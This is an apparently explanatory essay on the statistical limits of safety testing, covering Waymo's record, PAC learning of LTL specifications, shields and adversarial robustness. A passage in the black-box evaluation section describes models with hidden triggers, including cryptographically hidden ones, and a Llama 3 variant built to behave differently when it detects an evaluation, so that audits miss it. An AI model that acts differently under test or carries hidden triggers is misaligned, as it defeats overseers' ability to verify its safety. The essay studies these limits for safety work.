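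The record also combines many versions of the software. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, points out in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) that the cars change constantly, and today's may differ from those that drove many of the recorded miles. Waymo acknowledges that it pools its releases, and explains that splitting the data would reduce its statistical power. That loss is severe for rare events. A release used for four weeks would drive about 16 million miles. Without a single death in that time, the 95% upper limit on its death rate would still be about 19 per 100 million miles, or 17 times the human rate. Waymo therefore judges each release by a separate set of tests and safety arguments before it goes into service, and uses the road record to check that process afterwards.

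The comparison covers only cities with little snow, and only surface streets because the cars have driven too few freeway miles. Good results on surface streets did not prevent trouble on freeways. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on 5 November 2026, and that another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic the next day. California then barred the company's driverless cars from its freeways. According to Waymo, there were no injuries or collisions, so these events would not appear in its injury statistics. They violate a different specification, roughly "never enter a closed construction zone", and an injury count does not bound how often that happens.

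Similar incursions had occurred in May. Sataua reports that Waymo paused its freeway rides, corrected the software and gradually resumed the rides from late July, but that California's regulators found the cars still entering construction zones. The corrected software was a new policy, and it was tested partly through public use. Waymo provides more than half a million rides a week on surface streets, so a fault that affects one ride in a million would occur there about once every two weeks.

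### A power cut across San Francisco

In December 2025, a power failure put traffic lights out across much of San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes robotaxis that froze mid-ride and stood in the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask for confirmation before they go. They got through more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but so many requests arrived at once that a backlog built up, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion.

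Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million driverless miles by then, and the procedure had worked in smaller outages. But those outages were weak evidence about a larger one, because each car's wait depended on how many cars were asking at the same time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the staff can answer 50 requests a minute. If 40 arrive each minute, the staff keep up for as long as the outage lasts. If 80 arrive, the queue grows by 30 cars every minute. An engineer could watch a thousand small outages and not see that growth, because requests never arrived faster than the staff could answer them.

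Some robotaxis also blocked other robotaxis, according to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, so clearing the jam could require moving particular cars first. That may be difficult for a system that treats each car as independent.

Waymo responded with a software update that gives the cars information about regional outages, so that they cross junctions with dead traffic lights more decisively. Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that after a mishandled blackout, regulators should demand some proof that the cars will cope with an earthquake. Miles driven on ordinary days cannot provide that proof. The blackout itself is limited evidence, because it tested the software Waymo used before the update.

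## Why sampling alone cannot rule out a rare move

Ten thousand trips without a crash support the claim that the delivery robot crashes on fewer than 0.03% of trips. More crash-free trips would lower that bound, but they could never show that no allowed move leads to a crash, as solving the game can. We can prove this limit of sampling with just two environments.

### Two buildings, one log

Suppose the robot always takes the short route. The door on that route cannot close in building A, but in building B it closes on each trip with probability *p*, and the robot then ends up where the environment can crash it. Judged by its worst case, the policy is safe in A and unsafe in B. An engineer watches *N* trips without knowing which building the robot is in. The engineer will always see *N* open doors in A, and will see the same in B with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ, the chance of a clean record from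 the last section.

Suppose a rule for judging safety from a log, whether or not it uses randomness, is right about A at least 95% of the time. Building A can produce only one log, so the rule must return "safe" for that log with probability at least 0.95. Building B produces the same log with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ, and "safe" is wrong there, so the rule is wrong about B with probability at least 0.95 × (1 − *p*)ᴺ. Lowering this bound to 5% takes about 2.94/*p* trips, which is 2,943 trips for *p* = 0.001 and 2.9 million for *p* = 0.000001.

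An engineer who knows that *p* is either zero or at least 0.001 can run enough trips to tell which. Without a known minimum, the engineer still has to stop at some *N*, and if *p* is 1/(100*N*), the rule is wrong about B 94% of the time. The number of trips needed grows without limit as *p* shrinks, so no fixed *N* is enough for every *p*. Choosing the trips cleverly does not help, because no trip in B reveals a closed door with probability above *p*. The engineer could always answer "unsafe", which is never wrong about B, but would then never declare a safe building safe, whatever the log showed.

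A door that closes once in a billion trips hardly matters over a fixed number of trips, because the two buildings then differ very little in risk. But G ¬*crash* has no time limit. If each closure has some fixed chance of ending in a crash, a robot that takes the short route forever in B will crash with probability one, however small *p* is. The probability of satisfying the specification is therefore 1 in A and 0 in B, so the rare closure matters even to someone who cares only about probabilities.

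### Two actions swapped

Yang and colleagues use such a jump to prove a theorem about learning. They require only a PAC guarantee, that with confidence 1 − δ the learned policy is within ε of the best. They also let the learner sample the outcome of any action in any state, which gives it more freedom than a real robot has.

The example uses two MDPs with the same starting state *g*, goal *h* and trap *q*. The system cannot leave *h* or *q*. In the first MDP, action 1 leads from *g* to *h* with probability *p*, action 2 leads from *g* to *q* with probability *p*, and otherwise the system stays in *g*. In the second MDP, the two actions are swapped. The learner must satisfy the formula F *h* ("eventually reach *h*"). Someone who knew which MDP this was could repeat the right action and reach *h* with probability one, though it could take very many steps if *p* is small.

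The proof starts from the fact that, for any policy, the probabilities of reaching *h* in the two MDPs add up to 1. Both actions leave *g* with the same probability, so when the policy leaves *g* follows the same distribution in both MDPs. Whichever action it takes when it leaves leads to *h* in one MDP and to *q* in the other. For example, a policy that reaches *h* with probability 0.8 in the first MDP reaches it with probability 0.2 in the second. The optimal value is 1 in both, so if ε is below ½, no policy is near-optimal in both.

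Suppose the learner's samples include no transition out of *g*. Such a log is equally likely in both MDPs, so the learner returns the same policy in each, or draws from the same distribution over policies. Its chances of being near-optimal in the first MDP and in the second therefore add up to at most one, so in at least one of them its chance is at most half.

A log of *N* samples contains no transition out of *g* with probability at least (1 − *p*)ᴺ. Even if the learner is always right once it has seen such a transition, it fails in one of the MDPs with probability at least ½(1 − *p*)ᴺ. This must not exceed δ, which gives

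*N* ≥ log(2δ)/log(1 − *p*).

For δ = 0.05, the learner needs at least 2,302 samples at *p* = 0.001 and about 2.3 million at *p* = 0.000001. The bound does not depend on the tolerance ε, so it is the same whether the learner may fall 49 percentage points short of the best policy or only one.

Yang and colleagues use a definition of PAC learning that lets the number of samples grow with the number of states, the number of actions, 1/ε and 1/δ. Here, with three states and two actions, all four quantities stay fixed as *p* shrinks. The required number of samples still grows without limit, so no learner can meet the definition.

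### Formulas that no fixed number of steps can settle

Learners also fail on the same pair of MDPs for G ¬*q* ("never reach *q*"), because any run that leaves *g* and avoids *q* ends in *h*. To cover other formulas, Yang and colleagues look for an "uncommittable" trajectory, which ends in a repeating loop. After any number of rounds, a change of course could still reverse whether the trajectory satisfies the formula. For example, a robot that circles safely for ever satisfies G ¬*crash* but could crash after any lap. A robot that circles for ever without reaching the goal violates F *goal* but could still go there after any lap.

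They then build a larger version of the two MDPs around this trajectory. The system repeats the loop, leaving with probability *p* at the end of each round. One action leads to a continuation that satisfies the formula and the other to one that violates it, and the second MDP swaps the two. Satisfying the formula is now equivalent to reaching *h* in the small example, so the same lower bound applies.

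Yang and colleagues show that such a trajectory exists for every formula that cannot always be decided in a fixed number of steps. They translate the formula into an automaton and look at its loops. If some satisfying trajectory has no finite part that confirms the formula, the automaton has an accepting loop with a path to a rejecting one. If some violating trajectory has no finite part that refutes the formula, the automaton has a rejecting loop with a path to an accepting one. If neither case applies, the formula is "finitary", meaning that for some fixed *H*, the first *H* steps of any trajectory determine whether it satisfies the formula. An LTL formula is therefore PAC-learnable only if it is finitary.

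Yang and colleagues also tested existing algorithms on the swapped-action example. They combined five ways of turning a formula into rewards with three standard learning methods, which gave 15 algorithms. They ran each with five values of *p* from 0.1 to 0.001 and 21 sample sizes from 10 to 100,000, with ε = 0.1, and repeated each run until they had a precise estimate of how often the algorithm returned a near-optimal policy. For each *p*, this success rate rose from 0 to 1 as the number of samples increased, but the algorithms needed many more samples when *p* was small. A second task, on a grid with traps, gave similar results.

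For a 90% success rate, the theorem requires at least 16 samples at *p* = 0.1 and at least 1,609 at *p* = 0.001. The experiment shows that this dependence on *p* appears in working software at quite ordinary probabilities, though it could not have proved the theorem, since an algorithm other than the fifteen tested might have done better. The conditions were favourable, because Yang and colleagues had picked settings that let all the algorithms converge within 100,000 steps. A user who does not know *p* cannot tell from the number of samples alone whether the algorithm has converged.

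Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, proved a related result at about the same time. In their example, the system can stay where it is or move permanently to a second place, and exactly one of the two places carries a tiny risk of failure at every step. They suppose that some learner returns at most *N* bad policies over an endless run. If the risk is small enough, the learner will probably see no failure in its first 2*N* + 1 steps, whichever place is risky. More than half of the policies it returns in those steps would have to be good if the first place is risky, and more than half would have to be good if the second is. At least one policy would then be good in both cases, but no such policy exists, so no such learner can exist either.

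This shows that no PAC algorithm handles all safety specifications. Yang and colleagues' result is stronger, because it applies to each non-finitary formula separately, but Alur and colleagues explain the cause. Safety specifications are not "robust", so a tiny error in an estimated probability can make the best policy for the estimated model worthless in the real environment. Discounted rewards, which give later steps less weight, change only slightly when the probabilities change slightly. That is why reinforcement learning can offer PAC guarantees for discounted rewards but not for G ¬*crash*.

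A learner can still find an optimal policy in the limit. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm that works in stages, assuming that the smallest transition probability is ½, then ¼, then ⅛ and so on, and tightening its tolerance at the same rate. With probability one, every policy it returns from some stage onwards is optimal. That stage depends on the true probabilities and on the gap between the best policy and the next best, neither of which the learner knows. An engineer who stops the algorithm therefore has no guarantee that it has reached that stage.

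### What a deadline changes

The other half of Yang and colleagues' theorem is that every finitary formula is PAC-learnable. The learner tracks the formula with an automaton, gives itself a reward of 1 if the run satisfies the formula within *H* steps, and applies a known algorithm for tasks of fixed length. The upper bound on the number of samples needed depends on the number of states and actions, *H*, ε and δ, but not on *p*.

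Rare moves stop being an obstacle for a PAC learner because it may ignore branches with a total probability below ε. A move with probability *p* per step occurs within *H* steps with probability at most *Hp*. In the swapped-action example, if *p* = 0.000001 and the goal is "reach *h* within 100 steps", even the best policy succeeds only about once in 10,000 attempts. With ε = 0.01, every policy is therefore near-optimal, including the one that always heads for the trap, so the learner can meet its guarantee without collecting any samples.

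The same allowance can permit a route that risks a crash. On the short route, the delivery robot crashes with probability 0.00001 per trip, so it completes a day of 100 trips with probability 0.999. The long route succeeds with probability 1. For the finitary goal "no crash in the first 100 trips", a PAC learner with ε = 0.01 may return either route. To exclude the short one, the engineer must set ε below 0.001. Reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.0005 multiplies the main term of the sample limit by 400, because that term grows with 1/ε². If the true crash probability is ten times lower, the learner may return the short route even with ε = 0.0005. Any positive ε permits some rare crash, and only ε = 0 would give a worst-case guarantee.

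A longer horizon makes the rare crash matter more. Over a year of deliveries, the short route has a 31% chance of a crash, which a learner with ε = 0.01 must account for. But the main term in the upper bound on samples grows with *H*³, so going from a day to a year multiplies it by about 49 million. A good algorithm may need far fewer samples than the bound. The engineer has to choose the horizon in advance, and the guarantee doesn't extend past it.

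### Checking a finished policy

Perhaps it is easier to check one given policy than to learn a good one. Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026) ask in *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* whether samples can establish that a fixed policy reaches its target with probability one. As proof, they look for a certificate that gives each state a number, zero or higher. From every state outside the target, this number must fall on average by at least a fixed amount per step. Since it cannot fall below zero, a policy with such a certificate reaches the target with probability one.

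Akshay and colleagues again use a counterexample with three states. The policy goes from a start state to a waiting state, then at each step either reaches the target with probability *p* or keeps waiting. A certificate exists exactly when *p* is above zero, but someone who has seen only waiting cannot tell whether *p* is zero. They conclude that without further knowledge of the MDP, no sample count based only on its size and the desired confidence is enough to produce or check a certificate. In the simplest case of their bound, 95% confidence requires at least 2,995 samples when *p* = 0.001.

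The result about checking is sound, by the same argument as for the two buildings. The proof about producing a certificate has a gap, because it assumes that a learner cannot return a correct certificate before it has seen the rare move. But a learner could guess one, since assigning 2 to the start, 1 to the waiting state and 0 to the target gives a valid certificate for every *p* above zero.

In the original example, a guessed certificate could happen to be valid. Swapping two states, in the manner of Yang and colleagues, closes this gap in the argument. Suppose there are two waiting states, *x* and *y*. In one environment, *x* leads to *y* and *y* leads to the target. In the other, *y* leads to *x* and *x* leads to the target. Each of these moves has probability *p*. A certificate must give *x* the higher number in the first environment and *y* the higher number in the second, so no single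 guess is valid in both. Even in the original example, a guess would be of little use, because the engineer could not know that it was valid.

### Triggers that tests seldom hit

So far we have assumed that the rare move is as rare in use as in the tests. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, studies what happens when it becomes common after release. The paper covers AI models under black-box testing, where the tester sees only inputs and outputs. An unsafe model behaves badly on certain inputs, called triggers, and exactly like a safe model on all others.

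The letters ε and δ have new meanings here. The probability that a test input is a trigger is at most ε, and the probability that an input in real use is a trigger is at least δ. The tester runs *m* randomly drawn test inputs. Each output has a loss between 0 (harmless) and 1 (worst), and *L* is the difference in average loss between triggers and other inputs. The tester wants to estimate the deployment risk, which is the average loss in real use. Srivastava proves that for any method of estimation, the expected error on either the safe or the unsafe model is at least

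(δ*L*/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ.

The last factor is the chance that the tests contain no trigger. In that case the safe and the unsafe model produce the same outputs, so the tester makes the same estimate for both. Their true risks differ by at least δ*L*, so the estimate is off by at least δ*L*/2 for one of them. If a coin toss decides which model the tester gets, the estimate is off by that much at least half the time, and multiplying the two halves gives the 4.

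Suppose that triggers make up one in 10,000 inputs during testing and one in ten during use, and that *L* = 1. After 1,000 tests, the expected error is still at least 0.023, where the risk at stake is 0.1. After 100,000 tests, the lower bound on this error falls to about one in a million, because the tests have almost certainly hit a trigger. Again, the difficulty is that the tester does not know ε.

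This can happen even when the model is not malicious. In one of Srivastava's examples, a self-driving car's test data include hardly any snow, but its owner lives where it snows on nearly every trip.

For a tester who chooses each input using the earlier answers, Srivastava scatters the triggers at random, so that every new input is a trigger with probability ε whatever those answers were. The expected error is then at least (ε*L*/4)(1 − *m*ε) for some model. In the example above, this is about 0.00002 after 1,000 tests, a thousandth of the bound for random tests. The bound is small because triggers scattered this way are on average as rare in use as in testing, which leaves little risk to miss. The theorem shows that choosing inputs in light of earlier answers does not always find the triggers, but it does not show that a large risk can go undetected.

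A hidden risk can be large only if whoever supplies the inputs in use knows where the triggers are. Srivastava's third result uses cryptography to keep that knowledge from the tester. The model reacts badly only to inputs that carry something like a valid password, which only the holder of a secret key can make. Every input in use may then be a trigger, while a tester with any realistic amount of computing power has almost no chance of finding one. The result depends on standard but unproved cryptographic assumptions. It also fails if the tester can independently run the function underlying the password check, because the tester could then construct a trigger.

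A model may also respond to signs that it is being tested. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version of Meta's Llama 3 built to switch behaviour when it detected features of an evaluation. Standard black-box audits could not distinguish it from a well-behaved model. If every test input has those features, more tests of the same kind cannot reveal how the model behaves without them. The demonstration shows that such a model can exist, but it does not show that ordinary training produces one.

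Even black-box testing on every input cannot guarantee that a model will behave well after a later update. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) proves that two models can give identical outputs on all inputs but differ in their internal parameters, so that the same harmless-looking update makes one misbehave and leaves the other well behaved.

Srivastava concludes that further safeguards, such as constraints on a model's design, inspection of its internals and monitoring after release, are "mathematically necessary" for worst-case assurance. The bounds do show that if a model may contain hidden triggers of the kind described, worst-case assurance requires something beyond black-box tests. But they do not show that any of the listed safeguards would provide it, and a monitor, for example, could also miss the triggers. Srivastava also acknowledges that the theorems concern worst-case models and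 do not imply that typical trained models have such triggers.

The paper includes one positive theorem, about a probe that predicts from the model's internals whether a trigger is active. Suppose the probe is right 90% of the time, both when a trigger is active and when none is. To estimate the deployment risk to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 62,000 inputs from real use and as many from testing. But by a standard bound on averages, a tester who could score the model's outputs on inputs from real use would need only about 740 of those inputs for the same precision, and no probe. Most of the benefit in this theorem therefore comes from access to inputs from real use, which the black-box tester in the other theorems does not have.

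## Prior knowledge that makes a guarantee possible

The swapped-action example defeats every learner because *p* can be arbitrarily small. An engineer who knows more about the environment than the log shows may be able to exclude such cases. Yang and colleagues sort earlier methods by how they avoid the impossibility theorem. Some methods handle only requirements with a deadline, or replace the LTL formula with a similar objective. Others add assumptions about the environment, or give a best-effort interval that is probably correct but may be too wide to be useful. The assumptions range from a single number to a complete model of the dangerous moves. None of them can come from the test log alone, so for each one we have to ask who could know it and what happens if it is wrong.

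### A lower bound on every probability

Suppose an engineer knows that every possible transition has probability at least *p*ₘᵢₙ. If a given next state never occurs in ln(δ)/ln(1 − *p*ₘᵢₙ) visits, the earlier formula for planning a test lets the engineer rule it out with confidence 1 − δ. With *p*ₘᵢₙ = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, that takes 459 visits.

In the delivery game, the critical position is W, where the environment can hit the robot. Suppose the engineer knows that if hits can happen there, they follow at least one visit in 100. The robot reaches W only when the door closes, about once in 1,000 trips, so 459 visits take about 459,000 trips, or more than 12 years at 100 trips a day. The actual hit rate is one visit in 100, so the robot would crash about 4.6 times on average during the test. The test finds a danger only by letting it happen, so it is better suited to a simulator than to a real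 building.

A single bound for the whole game must be even lower, because it has to hold for the rarest move anywhere. The door closes with probability 0.001, so *p*ₘᵢₙ can be at most 0.001. With *p*ₘᵢₙ = 0.001, the engineer needs 4,603 visits to W, or about 126 years of deliveries.

Prior knowledge lets the engineer make a claim about runs of any length. Suppose the robot makes 4,603 trips on the long route and always returns to the depot. By the calculation for clean records, the engineer can conclude with 99% confidence that anything else happens on less than one trip in 1,000. If the engineer also knows that no possible move is that rare, they can conclude with the same confidence that nothing else can happen, and that the robot can take the long route forever.

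Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2014), in *Verification of Markov Decision Processes using Learning Algorithms*, used such a bound to obtain one of the first PAC guarantees for goals without a deadline in MDPs. Their algorithm also needs upper limits on the number of states and on the number of actions per state. It keeps a lower and an upper bound on the best achievable probability of reaching a target, and narrows the gap between them as it collects samples. Loops are the main difficulty, because a robot that has circled the same three rooms for an hour may be stuck or may not have found the way out yet. If *p*ₘᵢₙ is known, enough laps without an exit are evidence, at any desired confidence, that the robot is stuck.

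The original algorithm was far too slow to use. In *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019) calculate that it would take about 10³³⁸ steps before it changed either bound on a benchmark with 272 states. The 2014 paper also contained a false lemma, whose proof treated dependent events as independent. Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024) corrected the lemma in *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* and left better handling of rare events to future work.

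Ashok and colleagues made the idea practical by counting how often each transition occurs. From *n* samples of an action, they take the observed frequency of each outcome and subtract a margin of √(ln(1/δ)/(2*n*)), which gives a number that is probably below the outcome's true probability. They assume that all the leftover probability leads to failure when computing the lower bound, and to success when computing the upper bound.

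In their example, an action has led to the target once and to a dead end four times. With δ = 0.1 the margin is 0.48, so the action leads to the dead end with probability at least 0.80 − 0.48 = 0.32, and to the target with probability at most 0.68. After 500 samples the interval is about 0.1 wide. The 2014 algorithm would need more than a billion steps on this example before its first update.

The permitted error has to cover every transition in the model, so each transition gets only a share of it. This adds relatively few visits, because the number required grows with the logarithm of 1/δ. Dividing an error of 1% among 1,000 transitions raises the number from 459 to 1,146.

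### Intervals that may say nothing

A user can stop Ashok and colleagues' algorithm at any time and get an interval that contains the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. In the worst case, though, the interval runs from 0 to 1, which is uninformative because every probability lies in that range.

Ashok and colleagues ran the algorithm for 30 minutes on each of 16 benchmark tasks. When it was given only *p*ₘᵢₙ, the interval shrank to less than 0.1 on six tasks, but on five it still ran from 0 to 1. When it was also given the number of possible next states for each action, the interval was narrower than 0.01 on 15 of the 16 tasks. With that number, the algorithm can rule out further next states as soon as it has seen them all, instead of needing hundreds of visits.

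An engineer can tell from an interval of 0 to 1 that the data do not support a conclusion, but cannot tell this from a log with no recorded failures.

A lower bound on probabilities is easiest to find when a description of the system exists. Ashok and colleagues mention chemical reactions, whose rates usually have known limits, and models written for the model checker PRISM, where a program can work out the smallest probability without building all the states. Nobody has such a description of the people in a building, and we cannot get the bound from the log either.

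If the bound is wrong, the stated confidence is wrong too. Suppose the engineer assumes *p*ₘᵢₙ = 0.01 for the whole delivery game, although the door closes on only one trip in 1,000. After 459 trips on the short route, there is a 63% chance that the door has never closed, in which case the engineer would declare with "99% confidence" that it cannot close.

Ashok and colleagues extend the method to games in which an opponent makes some of the moves, but only by assuming that the tester can choose those moves during sampling, or that the opponent plays fairly and does not save its best move until after the test.

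### Knowing which moves are possible

*Learning-Based Mean-Payoff Optimization in an Unknown MDP under Omega-Regular Constraints* (Křetínský, Pérez and Raskin, 2018) considers a designer who knows exactly which states each action can lead to, but not the probabilities or the rewards. It also assumes a lower bound on the probabilities. The policy must satisfy a specification and, subject to that, earn as much reward per step as possible in the long run. The specification can be any LTL formula, once the designer has translated it into an automaton.

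Their main results concern environments in which the system can always get from any state to any other. If the specification is achievable with probability one, a policy with finite memory can achieve it with that probability. If it is achievable on every branch, a policy with unlimited memory can achieve it on every branch. In both cases, with probability at least 1 − γ, the policy's average reward is within ε of the best that the specification permits, where the designer can choose ε and γ as small as desired.

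One of their examples shows how the almost-sure guarantee works. The system repeatedly chooses between two actions, *a* and *b*, whose outcomes depend on two unknown rates, *x* and *y*. Action *b* earns more on average if *x* is greater than *y*, and otherwise *a* does. The specification requires the system to visit a certain state again and again, and only *a* can lead there.

The policy first tries both actions many times to estimate the rates. By a standard bound, about 22,000 tries of each action are enough to get both estimates within 0.01 of the true rates with 95% confidence. If the estimates favour *a*, the policy can play *a* forever. If they favour *b*, playing *b* forever would violate the specification, so the policy plays *b* for *K* turns, then *a* once, and repeats this cycle forever. If a turn with *a* earns at most one unit less than a turn with *b*, then with *K* = 99 the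 turns with *a* lower the average earned per turn by at most 0.01 units.

The policy plays *a* infinitely often, and each play has a positive chance of reaching the required state. The policy therefore visits that state infinitely often with probability one, even if the estimates are wrong. An unlucky sample can make the policy favour the worse action and lose reward, but cannot make it violate the specification.

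A sure guarantee takes more care because it must hold on every branch. In another of their examples, always playing *a* satisfies the specification on every branch. Action *b* may earn more, but it satisfies the specification only if the system keeps reaching a certain state, which happens with some unknown probability on each try. When *b* looks better, the policy plays it in longer and longer episodes. If an episode ends without reaching that state, the policy switches to *a* for good. On every branch, either all episodes reach the state or the policy ends up playing *a* forever, and both satisfy the specification.

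The growing episodes keep the policy from giving up too easily. Suppose each try succeeds with probability 0.1, the first episode has 100 tries, and each later episode has 10 more than the one before. The chance that any episode ever fails is about 0.00004. If every episode had 100 tries, one would eventually fail with probability one, and the policy would lose the better reward. But a policy needs unlimited memory to count the tries in episodes that grow without limit.

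Křetínský and colleagues suggest that a designer may know the support from earlier observation of the system, or may trust a model's list of transitions but not its probabilities. If the list comes from observation, the designer again has to decide how many visits are enough to rule out an unseen transition.

If the list omits a possible move, both guarantees can fail, as the proof for the delivery game did in a building with a forklift. If the list includes an impossible move, a sure guarantee still holds, because the policy satisfies the specification whether or not that move occurs. An almost-sure guarantee may fail, because if *a* cannot lead to the required state, the policy will play it forever without getting there. A designer who solves a game can safely add doubtful moves, but here the designer needs the exact list. An error in the lower bound on probabilities matters less, because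 the method uses that bound to decide how long to learn. The policy may then earn less than promised, but it still satisfies the specification.

### Shields that block unsafe actions

For safety specifications such as "never crash", a designer can separate safety from learning completely by first working out which actions are safe and then letting an ordinary reinforcement learner choose among them. Křetínský and colleagues cite several papers that do this, including *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) by Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, but warn that the same two-step approach can lose a lot of reward when the specification includes recurring goals.

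*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a shield as a function that assigns each state a set of allowed actions. If the learner picks an allowed action, the shield does not interfere. Otherwise the learner must take an allowed action instead, such as the allowed action it currently rates highest.

For the delivery robot, a worst-case shield allows only the long route at the depot. The learner may still experiment with anything that does not affect safety, such as the order of its deliveries. As long as the model is right, the robot cannot crash, even if the learner is poor. This protection holds from the first trip, whereas the methods with a known support or a lower bound on probabilities need many samples before their estimates are useful. The shield also needs a model only of what affects safety.

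Many shields allow a small risk. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents software that builds such shields for small grid worlds. It generates a PRISM model from the environment, computes the risk of every action in every state, and gives the learner a list of allowed actions at each step. In one environment, the agent must cross slippery ground near lava. The experimenters trained it with risk limits of 0.01 and 0.001, and the limit determined how far it had to stay from the lava. They also trained an agent with a limit of zero and a shield that assumed an adversary. That agent could concentrate on its task because it did not have to learn by trial and error how to avoid harm.

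Limiting the risk of each choice does not limit the total risk over a long run. A shield that checks each choice separately against a risk limit of 0.001 would allow the short route every time, even though the robot would very probably crash at least once in 300,000 trips.

The guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the safety model. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that statistical errors undermine the shield's guarantee when a designer estimates the model's probabilities from data. Its method learns a set of possible values for each safety-relevant probability and computes a shield from those sets. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) describes other shields that learn their safety model during training, including one that blocks any action that leads too close to the unsafe states in the learned model. Such methods can be provably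 safe if the designer has a formal guarantee of the model's accuracy, which again has to come from prior knowledge or from samples.

Learning the safety model also creates a trade-off between safety and exploration, as *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding* describes. If a shield always blocks the short route, the robot collects no data about the door, so nobody finds out whether the shield is too strict. Letting the robot sometimes ignore the shield allows it to collect those data but risks a crash.

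A designer may instead have a safe backup policy. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) combines one with a Gaussian process that learns how the system moves and estimates how uncertain its own predictions are. The backup policy takes over only when necessary. Even a correct model is of limited help if the designer only samples from it. The paper notes that an older method, which checks safety by sampling from a known stochastic model, scales poorly and loses any meaningful guarantee when the required safety level is high.

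In the grid worlds, the software generates the safety model from the environment, so the two should agree. For a real building, somebody has to write the model. If that person forgets the forklift on the long route, the shield can do harm. A learner might find out from experience that the long route is dangerous and choose the short one, and the shield would send it back to the long route.

### Noise that the policy adds itself

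An adversary may change only what the policy sees, for example by altering pixels in a camera image. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) proves that samples can support a guarantee against such changes even though the adversary chooses them, but the designer has to know a limit on the total size of the changes.

At each step, the adversary perturbs the numbers that make up the observation. The square root of the sum of all the squared changes over the whole episode must not exceed the limit *B*. The adversary can watch everything that has happened so far and save its budget for the moments that matter most. As a defence, the policy adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every observation before it picks an action.

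Suppose this noisy policy succeeds with probability at least *p* when nobody interferes. Kumar and colleagues prove that under any attack within the budget, it succeeds with probability at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *B*/σ),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. An engineer can estimate *p* by running the policy without an attack. After 10,000 episodes without a failure, the usual 95% lower limit on *p* is about 0.9997. The policy then succeeds with probability at least 0.99 if *B* = σ, 0.92 if *B* = 2σ and 0.67 if *B* = 3σ.

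The simplest case has one step and a single-number observation. The policy sees the true number plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and an attack can shift the centre of the noise by up to *B*. Any value the policy sees under attack could also occur in a clean episode, though with a different probability, so clean episodes contain evidence about how the policy responds to it. In the worst case, the policy succeeds exactly when the noise plus the perturbation is below some threshold. If the clean success probability is *p*, this threshold is σΦ⁻¹(*p*), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. An adversary that raises the centre by *B* reduces the success probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *B*/σ).

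Longer episodes are harder to analyse because the policy's actions may reveal what noise it drew, and the adversary can adapt its next perturbation. Kumar and colleagues show that the adversary gains nothing by randomising, and that in the worst case it does as well by using its entire perturbation budget on one number in the first observation, which reduces the problem to the one-step case. They also construct a one-step game that attains the bound exactly, so nobody can improve the bound without further assumptions.

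An adversary can decide when a door closes, but it cannot control the noise in policy smoothing. The designer chooses the noise distribution, and the policy draws from it both in testing and in use. The proof requires that the adversary cannot predict the noise. If it could, perhaps because of a faulty random number generator, it could choose each perturbation to suit the noise about to be added, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

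Kumar and colleagues tested the method on two control tasks and two video games, using 10,000 episodes to compute each guarantee. In balancing a pole on a cart and in a one-round version of Pong, the average score they could guarantee against every attack was higher than the score undefended policies achieved under a practical attack. When they attacked the noisy policies, those policies scored much higher than guaranteed, but the researchers could not tell whether the guarantee was too low or the attack too weak.

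For a full game of Pong, played until one player has scored 21 goals, the guarantee was useless. The formula allows for an environment in which one early perturbation ruins everything that follows, but in Pong one round has little effect on the next. The budget also has to cover the whole game. An adversary who changes every observation by 0.1σ uses a budget of σ in 100 steps and 10σ in 10,000 steps. With the clean record above, the guaranteed success probability falls from 0.99 to almost zero. The designer could increase σ to compensate, but more noise also makes it harder for the policy to succeed without an attack, which lowers *p*.

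Kumar and colleagues take *B* as given. A designer might derive it from what an attacker could do to a particular sensor, but an attacker who covers a camera with a cloth would exceed most such limits. If the designer underestimates *B*, the formula still gives a guarantee for the true value, though a weaker one.

The guarantee covers only perturbed observations. It assumes that the environment behaves as it did in the clean episodes, because the estimate of *p* comes from them. If someone closes the door on the delivery robot more often in use than in testing, *p* changes, and the 10,000 episodes no longer provide a bound on how often the robot fails.

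## Opponents that choose the moves testing missed

The adversary in policy smoothing changes what the policy sees, but an opponent in a game doesn't need to. If it can study the policy beforehand, it can choose the legal moves that the policy handles worst. How often ordinary opponents make those moves then doesn't predict how often this one will.

Suppose a game-playing policy loses only when play reaches one position, and ordinary opponents get there once in ten million games. An engineer who watches a million of these games has a 90% chance of seeing no loss. An opponent who knows about the position and can steer play there in nine games out of ten wins those games.

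### Best responses and exploitability

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Let *u*(π, β) be the average payoff of a policy π against an opponent β. A best response to π is an opponent that makes this payoff as low as possible. Let *v* be the value of the game, which is the highest average payoff that any policy can guarantee against all opponents. The exploitability of π is

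*v* − min_β *u*(π, β),

or how far a best response pushes the policy below what a perfect player could guarantee.

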